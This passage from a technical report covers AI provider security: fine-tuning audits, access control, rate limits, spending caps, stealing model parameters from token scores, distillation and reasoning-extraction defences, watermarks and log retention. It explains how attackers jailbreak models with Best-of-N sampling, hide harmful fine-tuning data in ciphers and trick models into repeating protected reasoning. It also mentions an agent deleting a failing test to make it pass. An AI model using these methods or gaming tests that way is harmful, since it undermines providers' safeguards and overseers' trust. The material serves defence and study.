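| All tools, including summaries of the full dataset and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training data and both models, with a second agent reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

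The 56.2% detection rate is the best result at a 1% false-positive rate and well over twice what the agent achieved from the training data alone, but it is fragile. The five benign models had 20 audits each, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. Allowing that one false alarm raised detection with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%. The arrangement with a second agent looks more dependable, since it flagged nearly half the harmful audits with no false alarms.

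Some false alarms were arguably justified. A model that Egler and colleagues trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Nobody intended harm, but the training weakened the model's safeguards. A provider therefore has to decide whether it is looking for malicious customers or unsafe models.

Even a 1% false-positive rate would create a lot of work. If a provider ran 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and ten were malicious, an auditor with these rates would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 honest customers. The auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so today's models may well do better. Egler and colleagues expected attackers to adapt, for example by writing training data that misleads the auditor, though their own attempts to distract it failed.

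#### Watching the model in use

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tests defences used after training against attacks that hide harmful content in a code. The tests covered seven harmful and six benign fine-tuned models. The most successful defence was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a request. Probes add little computation, and they detected harmful requests with over 99% accuracy and "low to moderate" false-positive rates, even when the requests used codes that were not in their training data.

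This figure isn't comparable with the 56.2%. The probe checks single requests to a model already in use, within one family of attacks, while the auditor checks a whole training job before release, across several families. The study also didn't test probes on the kind of attack that Davies and colleagues describe. The provider could still use both, since the probe would then check every request to a harmful model that got past the audit.

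A third approach, used in *Antibody*, changes the training so that harmful examples have less influence on the model. An and colleagues propose a method that works on individual tokens, so it can act on a harmful passage within an ordinary example. Both methods can help even if the provider hasn't identified a dishonest customer.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026. From 2 July, OpenAI excluded those that had not called a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Nobody will be able to start a new job from 6 January 2027. OpenAI does not give a reason in the notice. Customers can keep calling their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying ones, so any harmful model that a customer has already trained may stay available for some time.

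### A hospital with three callers

Suppose Dr Adeyemi's hospital uses a model API for three purposes. An application drafts letters to patients, a research team analyses old records, and a coding agent maintains the hospital's software. The hospital gives each its own workspace and key.

| | Letter application | Research team | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One mid-priced model | Any general model | One coding model |
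| Endpoints | Generation, files | Generation, files, batch jobs | Generation, files |
| Tools | None | Statistics software | Code search, test runner |
| Fine-tuning | No | Only after a review of the dataset | No |
| Administration | No | No | No |
| Conditions | Hospital network; the doctor is on duty and the patient is on her ward | Records with names and addresses removed | Test systems only; a programmer approves every change |
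| Spending limit | $200 a day | $3,000 a month | $50 a day |

At 2.10 p.m. Dr Adeyemi asks for a discharge letter for a patient on her ward, and the request passes every check:

1. The application confirms that she is on duty and that the patient is on her ward.
2. It sends the patient's notes and its key to the provider from the hospital's network.
3. The provider matches the key to the letter workspace and confirms that it may use this model and endpoint.
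4. The provider checks the workspace's remaining quota.
5. The model drafts the letter.

Ten minutes later the coding agent is investigating a crash. It finds a file identifier in an error log and requests the file, which is another patient's letter. The agent's key is valid and allows it to read files, because it stores its test results as files. A provider that checked only the key and the endpoint would return the letter. This provider refuses because it also checks which workspace the file belongs to. Anthropic likewise runs every request in exactly one workspace, and the request can reach only the files and batches in that workspace.

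OWASP calls the omission of that last check "broken object level authorization", and RAND lists several controls against it. The caller is allowed to use the endpoint but changes the identifier in the request and receives something that belongs to someone else, perhaps another customer of the same provider. This happens when the server looks up "file 8812" instead of "file 8812 in this caller's workspace". In broken *function* level authorization, by contrast, the caller reaches an endpoint that should have been closed to them.

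Long random identifiers are harder to guess, but they don't fix the flaw, because identifiers turn up in logs, links and emails. The coding agent didn't have to guess any. Workspaces don't fully protect the patients' letters either, because the letters are all in one workspace and the application's key can open any of them. Only the application can check that a letter concerns a patient on the doctor's ward. If its programmers forget to include that check, the application has the same flaw as the housing charity's website, even though its requests pass all the provider's checks.

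### The token bucket

Permissions don't limit how often callers use them, so providers also set quotas. Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a method called a token bucket. A "token" here is a permit to send one request, not a word fragment that a model processes.

The bucket holds at most *B* permits and gains *r* new ones per second until it is full. Each request uses one, and the provider rejects requests that arrive when the bucket is empty. Over a period of *t* seconds, a caller can use the permits that were in the bucket at the start, at most *B*, plus those that arrive during the period, at most *rt*. So:

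requests in time *t* ≤ *B* + *rt*

With a capacity of 60 permits and one new permit per second, a caller can make at most 60 + 3,600 = 3,660 requests in an hour. The capacity limits the size of a burst, but the refill rate matters far more over longer periods. In a day, the same caller could make at most 86,460 requests, only 60 of them from the initial stock.

A simpler method is to count requests and reset the count every minute. A caller with a limit of 60 a minute could then send 60 requests just before the reset and 60 just after it, making 120 within two seconds. The bucket would allow at most 62 in that time.

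Customers can't tell from a published rate how large a burst the provider will accept. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests per minute as one per second. Most of the requests from a program that sends ten at once could then fail, even if the program is far below its limit for the minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a separate limit on how quickly traffic can grow. Once a customer reaches a million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

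### Counting tokens, open requests and money

Providers limit tokens (word fragments) per minute as well as requests, because requests to a language model vary widely in size. One might be a ten-word question, and the next might contain a thousand pages of medical records. Request limits alone work well for a service where every request takes about the same amount of computation.

OpenAI and Anthropic count tokens against a customer's quota differently. OpenAI counts either its estimate of the request's size or the maximum answer length the customer has set, whichever is larger, so a program that sets the maximum too high uses up more quota than necessary. Anthropic counts the output tokens the model produces, and normally excludes input text already cached from an earlier request. A customer with a limit of two million input tokens per minute and 80% of its input cached can therefore process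 ten million input tokens per minute.

Long tasks need a limit on concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once. Average concurrency equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average duration. If the hospital starts one request per second and each takes two seconds, about two are open at any time. If each is an agent's task that takes ten minutes, about 600 are open at the same request rate. Anthropic's limit on waiting batch requests is similar, because each request counts until the model has processed it.

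Spending limits matter because models have different prices, so the same number of tokens can produce very different bills. They are also the easiest limits for a hospital's finance department to set.

The table shows the standard limits that both companies published in late November 2026. OpenAI's figures are for GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Terra, and Anthropic's are for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Tier | Spending per month | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
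|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Build | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI: Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI: Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic: Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out |
| Anthropic: Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out |
| Anthropic: Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out |

These limits are high compared with what an abuser needs. A fraudster on OpenAI's lowest paid tier could request 400 emails impersonating a bank in about five seconds. Copying a model by asking it two million questions would take longer. At 500 tokens per question, including the answer, that is a billion tokens, or just under 17 hours at a million tokens per minute.

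The spending limit would probably stop the copying sooner, since $500 pays for a billion tokens only if they cost 50 cents per million on average. But once customers have bought $500 of credit in total, OpenAI automatically moves them to its top tier, where the limit is $200,000 a month. That is little obstacle to a company willing to pay for what it copies.

### Spending caps

Customers can set lower limits themselves, and a spending cap is one of the few controls that limit the cost of a theft nobody has noticed. Suppose someone steals the letter application's key and uses it for three weeks, about as long as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used theirs. With a cap of $200 a day, the bill for those 21 days cannot exceed $4,200.

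OpenAI and Anthropic offer monthly caps, so the hospital would have to enforce a daily cap itself, for instance at a gateway. A cap of $6,000 a month allows the same total over 30 days as $200 a day, but a thief could spend all of it on the first afternoon. If the three weeks ran past the end of the month, the cap would reset and the thief could spend another $6,000, for a total of $12,000.

Some controls that look like caps are only warnings. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while traffic continues, from a hard limit, which makes requests fail. The customer has to turn on the hard limit, and even then spending can slightly exceed the set amount because enforcement isn't instant. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *Project limits not being respected*, a user described setting a $1 project budget as a test and getting a warning email while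 requests kept going through. That post seems to predate the current hard limits.

Claude Platform on AWS has no spend limits, and AWS refers customers to its own billing controls. Anthropic doesn't allow a spend limit on the default workspace, so a customer that never creates another workspace can limit spending only for the whole organisation.

A cap can also lock out the hospital's own doctors. The thief and the doctors draw on the same $200, so if the thief spends it by 9 a.m., no doctor can draft a letter until the next day. Separate caps for each workspace keep the research team and the coding agent running, and an alert at, say, half the cap gives somebody a chance to investigate before the doctors are cut off.

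Programmers need to handle the error for reaching a spending cap differently from an ordinary rate limit error. Once a customer reaches the monthly cap for its Anthropic tier, a program that waits and retries will keep failing until the next month unless somebody raises the limit.

A spending cap limits only the bill. Downloading a patient's letter may cost almost nothing, so a thief could take every file in the workspace without coming near $200. Preventing or detecting such theft requires permissions and monitoring.

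### What quotas cannot do

Quotas apply equally to good and bad requests, so a patient abuser can stay below them indefinitely. Their effect also depends on whose requests the provider counts together. RAND advises limiting requests from each "source entity", which could mean a key, an account, a network address or a person. Anthropic lets customers divide their quota among workspaces, but neither its standard limits nor OpenAI's apply to individuals. OpenAI therefore recommends that deployers set a limit for each of their own users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. For example, a hospital that uses a model to draft letters might allow each doctor 50 a day.

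A per-account limit doesn't cap the total usage of a person who has many accounts. If each account can spend $500 a month, one person with 5,000 accounts can spend $2.5 million without exceeding the limit on any of them. Halving the limit would halve that total, but the person could make up the difference by opening another 5,000 accounts, while honest customers would have half their quota.

Lower limits for new accounts make it harder to get around limits by spreading use across many accounts. Anthropic may start new organisations on an Evaluation tier, with limits below the standard ones, and raises them as the organisation builds up a history of use. It describes this tier as part of its defence against fraud. Someone with 5,000 new accounts has to run them all at low volume for a while before they are much use, which gives the provider time to notice them. Lower starting limits don't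 help against stolen keys, which come with the higher limits their real owners have earned.

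## Limiting what each response reveals about the model

Quotas limit how many answers a copier can collect. A provider can also limit what each answer reveals, and the right restriction depends on whether the copier wants the model's parameters (its weights) or its abilities. Recovering parameters requires precise numbers, which some APIs return as scores alongside the text. To reproduce abilities, a copier trains a second model, the student, on the text itself, especially text in which the first model works through a problem. Removing the scores therefore protects the parameters, but a copier can still reproduce the model's abilities if the provider shows all the reasoning.

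### What token scores reveal

Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Its last layer computes the scores with one multiplication:

*z* = *Wh*

Here *h* is a list of *d* numbers that the model has computed from the text so far, where *d* is the hidden size. *W* is a table of parameters with a row of *d* numbers for each token. The result, *z*, has one score per token. A large model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of a few thousand, so it derives 100,000 scores from a few thousand numbers, and the scores can't vary independently.

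A toy model with five tokens and a hidden size of two shows the pattern:

| Token | Row of *W* | Score for prompt A, *h* = (2, 1) | Score for prompt B, *h* = (1, 2) | Score for prompt C, *h* = (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| bird | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| cow | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A customer sees only the scores. In every row, the score for prompt C equals the score for A plus twice the score for B. For "bird", that is 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. The scores for any fourth prompt would also be a mixture of A and B, because *h* has only two numbers. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be mixed. The rank can't exceed the hidden size, *d*, however many prompts a copier tries. The copier can therefore add prompts until the rank stops rising, at which point it normally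 equals *d*.

The same columns reveal most of *W*. The copier can't distinguish *W* from *WG* using the scores, where *G* is any invertible *d* × *d* table, because *WG* gives the same scores when *G*⁻¹*h* replaces *h*. In the toy case, the copier is left with the four unknown numbers in *G* instead of the ten in *W*.

APIs usually return log probabilities instead of raw scores. For a given prompt, the two differ by the same amount for every possible next token, so a copier can cancel that amount by subtracting one token's log probability from all the others.

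Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only a few of the likeliest tokens, but a separate setting let customers make any token likelier. By combining the two features, the researchers could obtain log probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary a few tokens at a time. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work and helped confirm the results.

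OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One remedy Carlini and colleagues proposed was to refuse requests that use both features at once. They estimated that having both made the attack about ten times cheaper, so refusing these requests would make it more expensive but not impossible.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), an independent study published days later, estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size at about 4,096. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) showed that scores also leak information about deployers. It reconstructed hidden prompts from the scores, in one case raising the share recovered exactly from 17% to 60%.

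None of this gives a copier a working model, because the last layer is one of many and can't generate text alone. Providers can also withhold scores with little effect on most customers, who only want the text, but they still have to return the text, which is what a copier needs to train a student model.

### Why copiers want the reasoning

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, includes an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The answer, 21, would teach a student model almost nothing about solving similar problems. The reasoning contains the method: 462 goes into 1071 twice with 147 left over, 147 goes into 462 three times with 21 left over, and 21 divides 147 exactly. A student model trained on that text learns to predict every step. On harder problems, the reasoning also shows which approaches the model tried and abandoned. An issue brief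 from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), calls this kind of output a prime target.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports results that Anthropic published in October 2026. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning instead scored 71.8%, solving about 43 fewer problems.

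The size of that protection depends on what the student would have scored without any of Claude's reasoning. The summaries prevented more than four-fifths of the gain if the student would have scored 70% anyway, but less than a third if it would have scored 50%.

O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning over high-level summaries in coding and defensive security. The student models had also received some light reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from which attempts succeed.

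Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that student models given further reinforcement learning after distillation could improve as much from data that current APIs readily supply as from full hidden reasoning. Tests that stop after distillation therefore probably overstate the value of hiding the reasoning, at least against a company that can afford the extra training. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues more generally that a defence can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another. Hiding the reasoning still makes copying more expensive, because the copier has to pay for the extra training.

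### Summaries and encrypted reasoning

Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but on recent models they get no readable reasoning by default. Either way, they pay for all the reasoning tokens. Google's Gemini models once showed their reasoning and then quickly stopped. Fear of distillation was probably one reason, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

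Claude still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, and the customer's program has to send the whole conversation back with each request. Anthropic therefore encrypts the full reasoning and returns it in a "thinking block." The program can't read the block, but it stores it and sends it back, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for the model.

Encryption keeps the customer from reading the block directly, but the model can read it, and a copier may be able to get the model to repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. A copier can also ask a model to explain, step by step, how someone might have reached a finished answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek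 doing this on a large scale. A student model can learn from such an explanation even though it isn't the original reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning also makes the model harder for honest users to supervise. O'Shei argues that customers pay for these tokens and need them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. For example, if a coding agent plans to fix a failing test by deleting it, a programmer reading the full reasoning could stop the agent before it acts. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, so the programmer might still see the plan there, but only if she has turned the summaries on and the summarising model included that detail. Otherwise she has to rely on reviewing the agent's actions.

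### Checking that earlier turns are unchanged

One common extraction technique is to edit the conversation that came before a thinking block, so that Claude decrypts its reasoning in a different context and prints it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers, describes a check meant to prevent this. For the hospital's coding agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends Claude its instructions, a list of tools and a long error log.
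2. Claude reasons about the log and asks the agent to run a test. The response includes an encrypted thinking block.
3. The agent runs the test and sends the result back, along with the whole conversation and the block.
4. The API compares the instructions, tools and messages before the block with those that produced it.
5. If they match, Claude can use its earlier reasoning. If they don't, the API returns an error.

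Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead. The request then succeeds, but Claude works without that reasoning. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's version always drops the affected blocks when someone edits an earlier message.

The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. This spared established customers some disruption, but someone who steals a key to an older account can use those four models without the check.

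Many developers have good reasons to edit a conversation, the most common probably being to save space. After a few hours, the hospital's agent may have sent so much text that its software replaces the oldest messages with a summary, which fails the check. Adding reminders to earlier messages or changing the list of tools can also fail it. Anthropic now offers its own ways to shorten a conversation and change tools partway through, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. Dropping the blocks is quicker to set up, but Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of output tokens the customer pays for.

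Removing private data can also mean losing the agent's reasoning. Suppose the error log turns out to contain a patient's name. In its technical guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic tells developers who delete such data to also delete every thinking block after its first appearance. If the name was in the first message, the agent loses all its reasoning and may have to repeat hours of work. The hospital should still delete the blocks, because the encrypted reasoning might mention the patient and nobody at the hospital can read it to check.

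### Tying reasoning to a model and an account

Anthropic also limits which models can read a block. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1. This prevents a copier from using a weaker model with weaker safeguards to extract a more advanced model's reasoning. If a program switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the API omits the unreadable blocks without returning an error, and Fable 5.1 can use them again when the program switches back.

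Reasoning from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. A copier who has saved thousands of transcripts therefore can't move them to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. The restriction protects privacy too. If a hospital programmer posts a transcript on a public forum to ask for help, readers can't use their own accounts to extract the encrypted reasoning, which might mention a patient.

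Honest customers will mostly have trouble noticing what has happened. If a contractor starts a task in her own account and hands the transcript to the hospital, the API won't return an error, but the hospital's next response may be slower, use more tokens and miss something Claude had already worked out. The API lists the omitted blocks in its response, so a developer who knows to look can find the cause.

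### Classifiers for extraction attempts

These checks don't stop somebody from asking for the reasoning in an otherwise unaltered conversation. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers to look for such requests, which Claude's API may refuse with the category "reasoning_extraction". 许 reports that the classifier has two stages and a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and that it has blocked several new techniques, including requests to restate earlier reasoning in another form. Two-stage systems typically run a lightweight check on all traffic and a slower, more accurate one on whatever the first flags. OpenAI also scans the text that its models send to tools, since a model could leak its reasoning there instead of in its answer.

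An error rate of 0.1% is low for a single question but can matter for an agent. If the classifier wrongly blocked one legitimate request in 1,000 at random, an agent that made 200 requests in a task would have an 18% chance of at least one interruption. The real error rate is lower, and the mistakes probably cluster in work that looks like extraction, such as asking an agent to justify each of its decisions for an auditor. Most customers would then never see a wrong refusal, but a few would see them often. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, so those few may also pay for answers they don't get.

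### How much less reasoning gets out

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) explains that this figure comes from Anthropic's own estimates of how many reasoning tokens distillers extracted on its platform. Those estimates can't include extraction that Anthropic hasn't noticed, so distillers who switched to a method that is harder to detect would appear to have stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tried to get around the full set of defences, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

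O'Shei reports that in an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. A test like this compares the two models more fairly than live traffic does, because the attackers' behaviour doesn't change between measurements. But it covers only attacks that OpenAI's testers thought of.

Cutting extracted tokens 100-fold also doesn't necessarily cut what a student model learns by as much. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues got strong results in competition mathematics by training a student model on only 1,000 problems with reasoning from a Gemini model. A copier with a billion tokens of reasoning would still have ten million after a 99% cut, enough for 1,000 problems at 10,000 tokens each. Reproducing a model's abilities across many fields presumably takes far more data,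 so the defences should hinder broad copying more than narrow copying.

Anthropic says these measures have also cost it meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. A provider that does nothing keeps that revenue, and distillers can move to whichever capable model has the weakest defences. Anthropic has therefore urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar measures.

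### Deliberately worse answers

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that copying is less useful. A copier that gets an error message can tell that the provider has detected its account, and the agencies report that some Chinese companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. Slightly worse answers don't alert the copier, and if it trains on these answers, which it has paid for, its own model gets worse.

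The alteration has to go unnoticed, but according to the agencies, the same companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures like this one. An honest customer with no reason to look for an alteration would almost certainly miss one subtle enough to pass those checks.

Providers will wrongly suspect some honest customers. Suppose a provider has 100,000 honest accounts and 50 that belong to distillers, and its detector catches 80% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts. If the provider altered its answers to every flagged account, it would affect 40 distillers and 100 honest customers. One of those customers might be the hospital's research team, which looks somewhat like a distiller because it sends 40,000 old records through the same prompt. The researchers would complain within the hour if the provider blocked their requests, but they might not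 notice altered answers and might publish the errors.

Researchers have tried to avoid this by changing only the reasoning and leaving the final answer correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that one early method, Antidistillation Sampling, preserved the model's accuracy but slowed it down. The model's reasoning also sometimes switched to another language partway through an English question.

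*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) describes a trade-off in earlier methods, where stronger protection often meant less accurate answers or less natural reasoning. Its own method edits the reasoning only after the model has answered, so the answer doesn't change. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) considers how easily changes to the reasoning can be detected. This addresses copiers' quality checks, but it also makes the changes harder for honest readers to notice.

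These methods suit providers that show their models' full reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI already hide it, so they could alter only summaries and answers. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of making outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers can meet that standard only if the detector almost never flags a legitimate customer. The case for doing so is strongest when the provider has independent evidence about the account, such as payment details shared with thousands of fake accounts. If the provider has only a suspicious pattern of questions, openly refusing seems better, because a wrongly suspected customer can object.

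### Watermarks and fingerprints

A provider that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it later with a watermark, a statistical pattern that the provider adds to its model's text and can detect with a secret key. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses the key to label part of the vocabulary "green" before each token and makes the model slightly favour green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are green, and the share is higher in watermarked text.

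A student trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the pattern, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. Suppose 52% of the student's tokens are green. That could easily be chance in a sample of 100 tokens, but in 10,000 tokens it would mean 5,200 green tokens where chance predicts about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A result four standard deviations above the average happens by luck roughly once in 30,000 tests. The provider can usually collect that much text if the suspected copier sells access to the student.

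*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies rewriting a model's reasoning both to make it less useful for training and to embed a watermark that the provider can verify. A watermark needs some freedom in the choice of words, so it works better in a long explanation than in code or an answer like "21". Heavy rewording or further training may weaken it.

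A fingerprint identifies a model by features it already has. Finlayson and colleagues showed that token scores can serve as one, because each model's scores follow a pattern set by its own *W*. This could expose a company running stolen weights, but not a distilled student, which normally has a different *W*.

Even a clear watermark in a rival's model does not prove that the rival queried the provider's model. Customers publish AI-written text all over the web, and the rival's model could have picked up the pattern from web pages in its training data. Using a different watermark key for each account would help, because the provider could then tell whether the rival's model had learned from text generated for thousands of ordinary customers or mostly for a few accounts that had sent two million questions about algebra.

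## Logs: what is kept, where, and who may read it

A provider can trace a copied model back to a few accounts only if it has kept some record of what those accounts did. It keeps such records in logs, which have an entry for each event. The information in them falls into four kinds:

- *Metadata* describes a request without its text, for example its time, account, model and length.
- *Content* is the text, images and files that the customer sent, and the model's answers.
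- *Derived signals* are what software has worked out from the content, such as a classifier's score or a short summary.
- *Audit records* list who has read or changed the rest.

Providers also store content because some features don't work without it. OpenAI calls this content application state and distinguishes it from abuse-monitoring logs. It includes uploaded files, which is why they can remain even under zero data retention.

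### What one record can answer

Suppose somebody steals the key to the hospital's letter application and uses it at night to write emails impersonating a bank. The provider's record of one request might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Kind | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 November 2026, 03:12:07 | Metadata | Was anybody at work? |
| Request ID | req_7f3a | Metadata | Which entry in the hospital's own log is the same event? |
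| Workspace | Letters | Metadata | Whose files and budget could the caller reach? |
| Credential ID | Key ending c91 | Metadata | Which key should the hospital revoke? |
| End-user code | None | Metadata | Which doctor sent this? |
| Network address | 203.0.113.45 | Metadata | Has any other account used this address? |
| Length | 310 tokens in, 1,950 out | Metadata | How much did the caller take, and at what cost? |
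| Outcome | Completed | Metadata | Did the caller get an answer? |
| Prompt and answer | Encrypted, for deletion on 14 December | Content | What did the caller want, and what did the model supply? |
| Fraud score | 0.93 | Derived signal | Why did the software flag this request? |
| Similar requests | 412 in 24 hours | Derived signal | Is this one odd letter or a campaign? |
| Access history | Reviewer 17, 14 November, 09:40, case 2203 | Audit record | Who has read the text since, and why? |

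The metadata is nearly enough to detect a stolen key and shut it off. The hour, the unfamiliar address and the missing doctor's code suggest that the request didn't come from the hospital's application, and the credential ID identifies the key to revoke. But nobody can check the fraud score without the text. A genuine letter about an unpaid hospital bill might also score highly, and a provider that kept the score but deleted the letter couldn't show that the score was wrong.

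Metadata can also be sensitive. A record that a law firm sent a model 900 pages the night before a merger would be valuable to a share trader, even without the prompt itself. Customers who choose the region where OpenAI stores their content cannot choose where it stores what it calls system data. This includes account details, usage statistics and other metadata, as well as output schemas, the templates that specify the form of an answer.

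Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns health organisations that the company caches schemas separately from messages, without the same protection. If the hospital's schema listed patients' names as the permitted values of a field, the names would stay in that cache for up to 24 hours after the schema was last used.

### How long the records last

| Record | Provider | Usual retention |
|---|---|---|
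| Abuse-monitoring logs for most endpoints | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| Answers from its main text endpoint, Responses | OpenAI | At least 30 days, unless the customer turns storage off |
| Saved conversations, files, batches, fine-tuning jobs | OpenAI | Until the customer deletes them |
| Prompts and answers of the most capable models | Anthropic | 30 days |
| Batch jobs | Anthropic | 29 days |
| Data from the code execution tool | Anthropic | Up to 30 days |
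| Inputs and outputs that safety systems flag | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
| Feed of account activity | Anthropic | 6 years |

Anthropic says the six-year feed doesn't include API customers' prompts or the answers they receive. A hospital that wants to be able to check next year which prompts its letter application sent therefore has to keep its own log.

Customers need approval for zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI also offers a milder alternative, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps content out of the abuse logs and leaves every feature working. OpenAI's ZDR also keeps content out of those logs, and it stops the two main text endpoints from saving answers, even if the customer's program is set to save them. Anthropic now calls its original version of ZDR "Legacy ZDR".

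Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its rules, and its two-year retention period for flagged text still applies. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible cases and has people review them.

Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) can use features it doesn't cover without noticing. If a hospital has ZDR and its coding agent uses Anthropic's code execution tool, the request goes through and the data may be kept for 30 days. Anthropic has a separate arrangement for customers covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It allows storage but requires encryption, access controls and audit logs, and the API rejects most requests that use an uncovered feature. For a hospital, rejecting these requests is probably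 safer than relying on every programmer to know which features are covered.

Anthropic has found that some actors abused zero data retention (ZDR) arrangements. In such cases, the provider has the metadata, its classifiers' results and any text they flagged, but not the unflagged requests that might explain those records.

### From "some record" to "readable record"

The case for keeping content runs like this:

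1. Some misuse shows only across several requests.
2. Software can't compare a request with earlier ones unless it has a record of them.
3. So some record must outlast each request.
4. So the provider must hold prompts and answers that it can read.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. The company's own staff might ask either question.

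In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets an answer. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. Software that checks each request separately doesn't take the earlier attempts into account.

Anthropic's September report on misuse also describes a network of fake dating apps whose AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play product. According to Anthropic, the deception was not visible within any single exchange, though Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm in a few sampled cases.

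These cases all support keeping a record, but only some support keeping the text. A running count of near-identical prompts from each account would reveal most Best-of-N attacks. Most of the dating network's accounts came through resellers, and Anthropic uses metadata to identify such accounts. Houze's example is the hardest to handle without text. Software could store a summary of each conversation, but the summary may omit a detail that later becomes important.

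How long logs are kept also limits what monitoring can find. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, which fits in a 30-day window. An attacker who asked Houze's two questions five weeks apart, or from accounts that nobody had linked, would escape the comparison.

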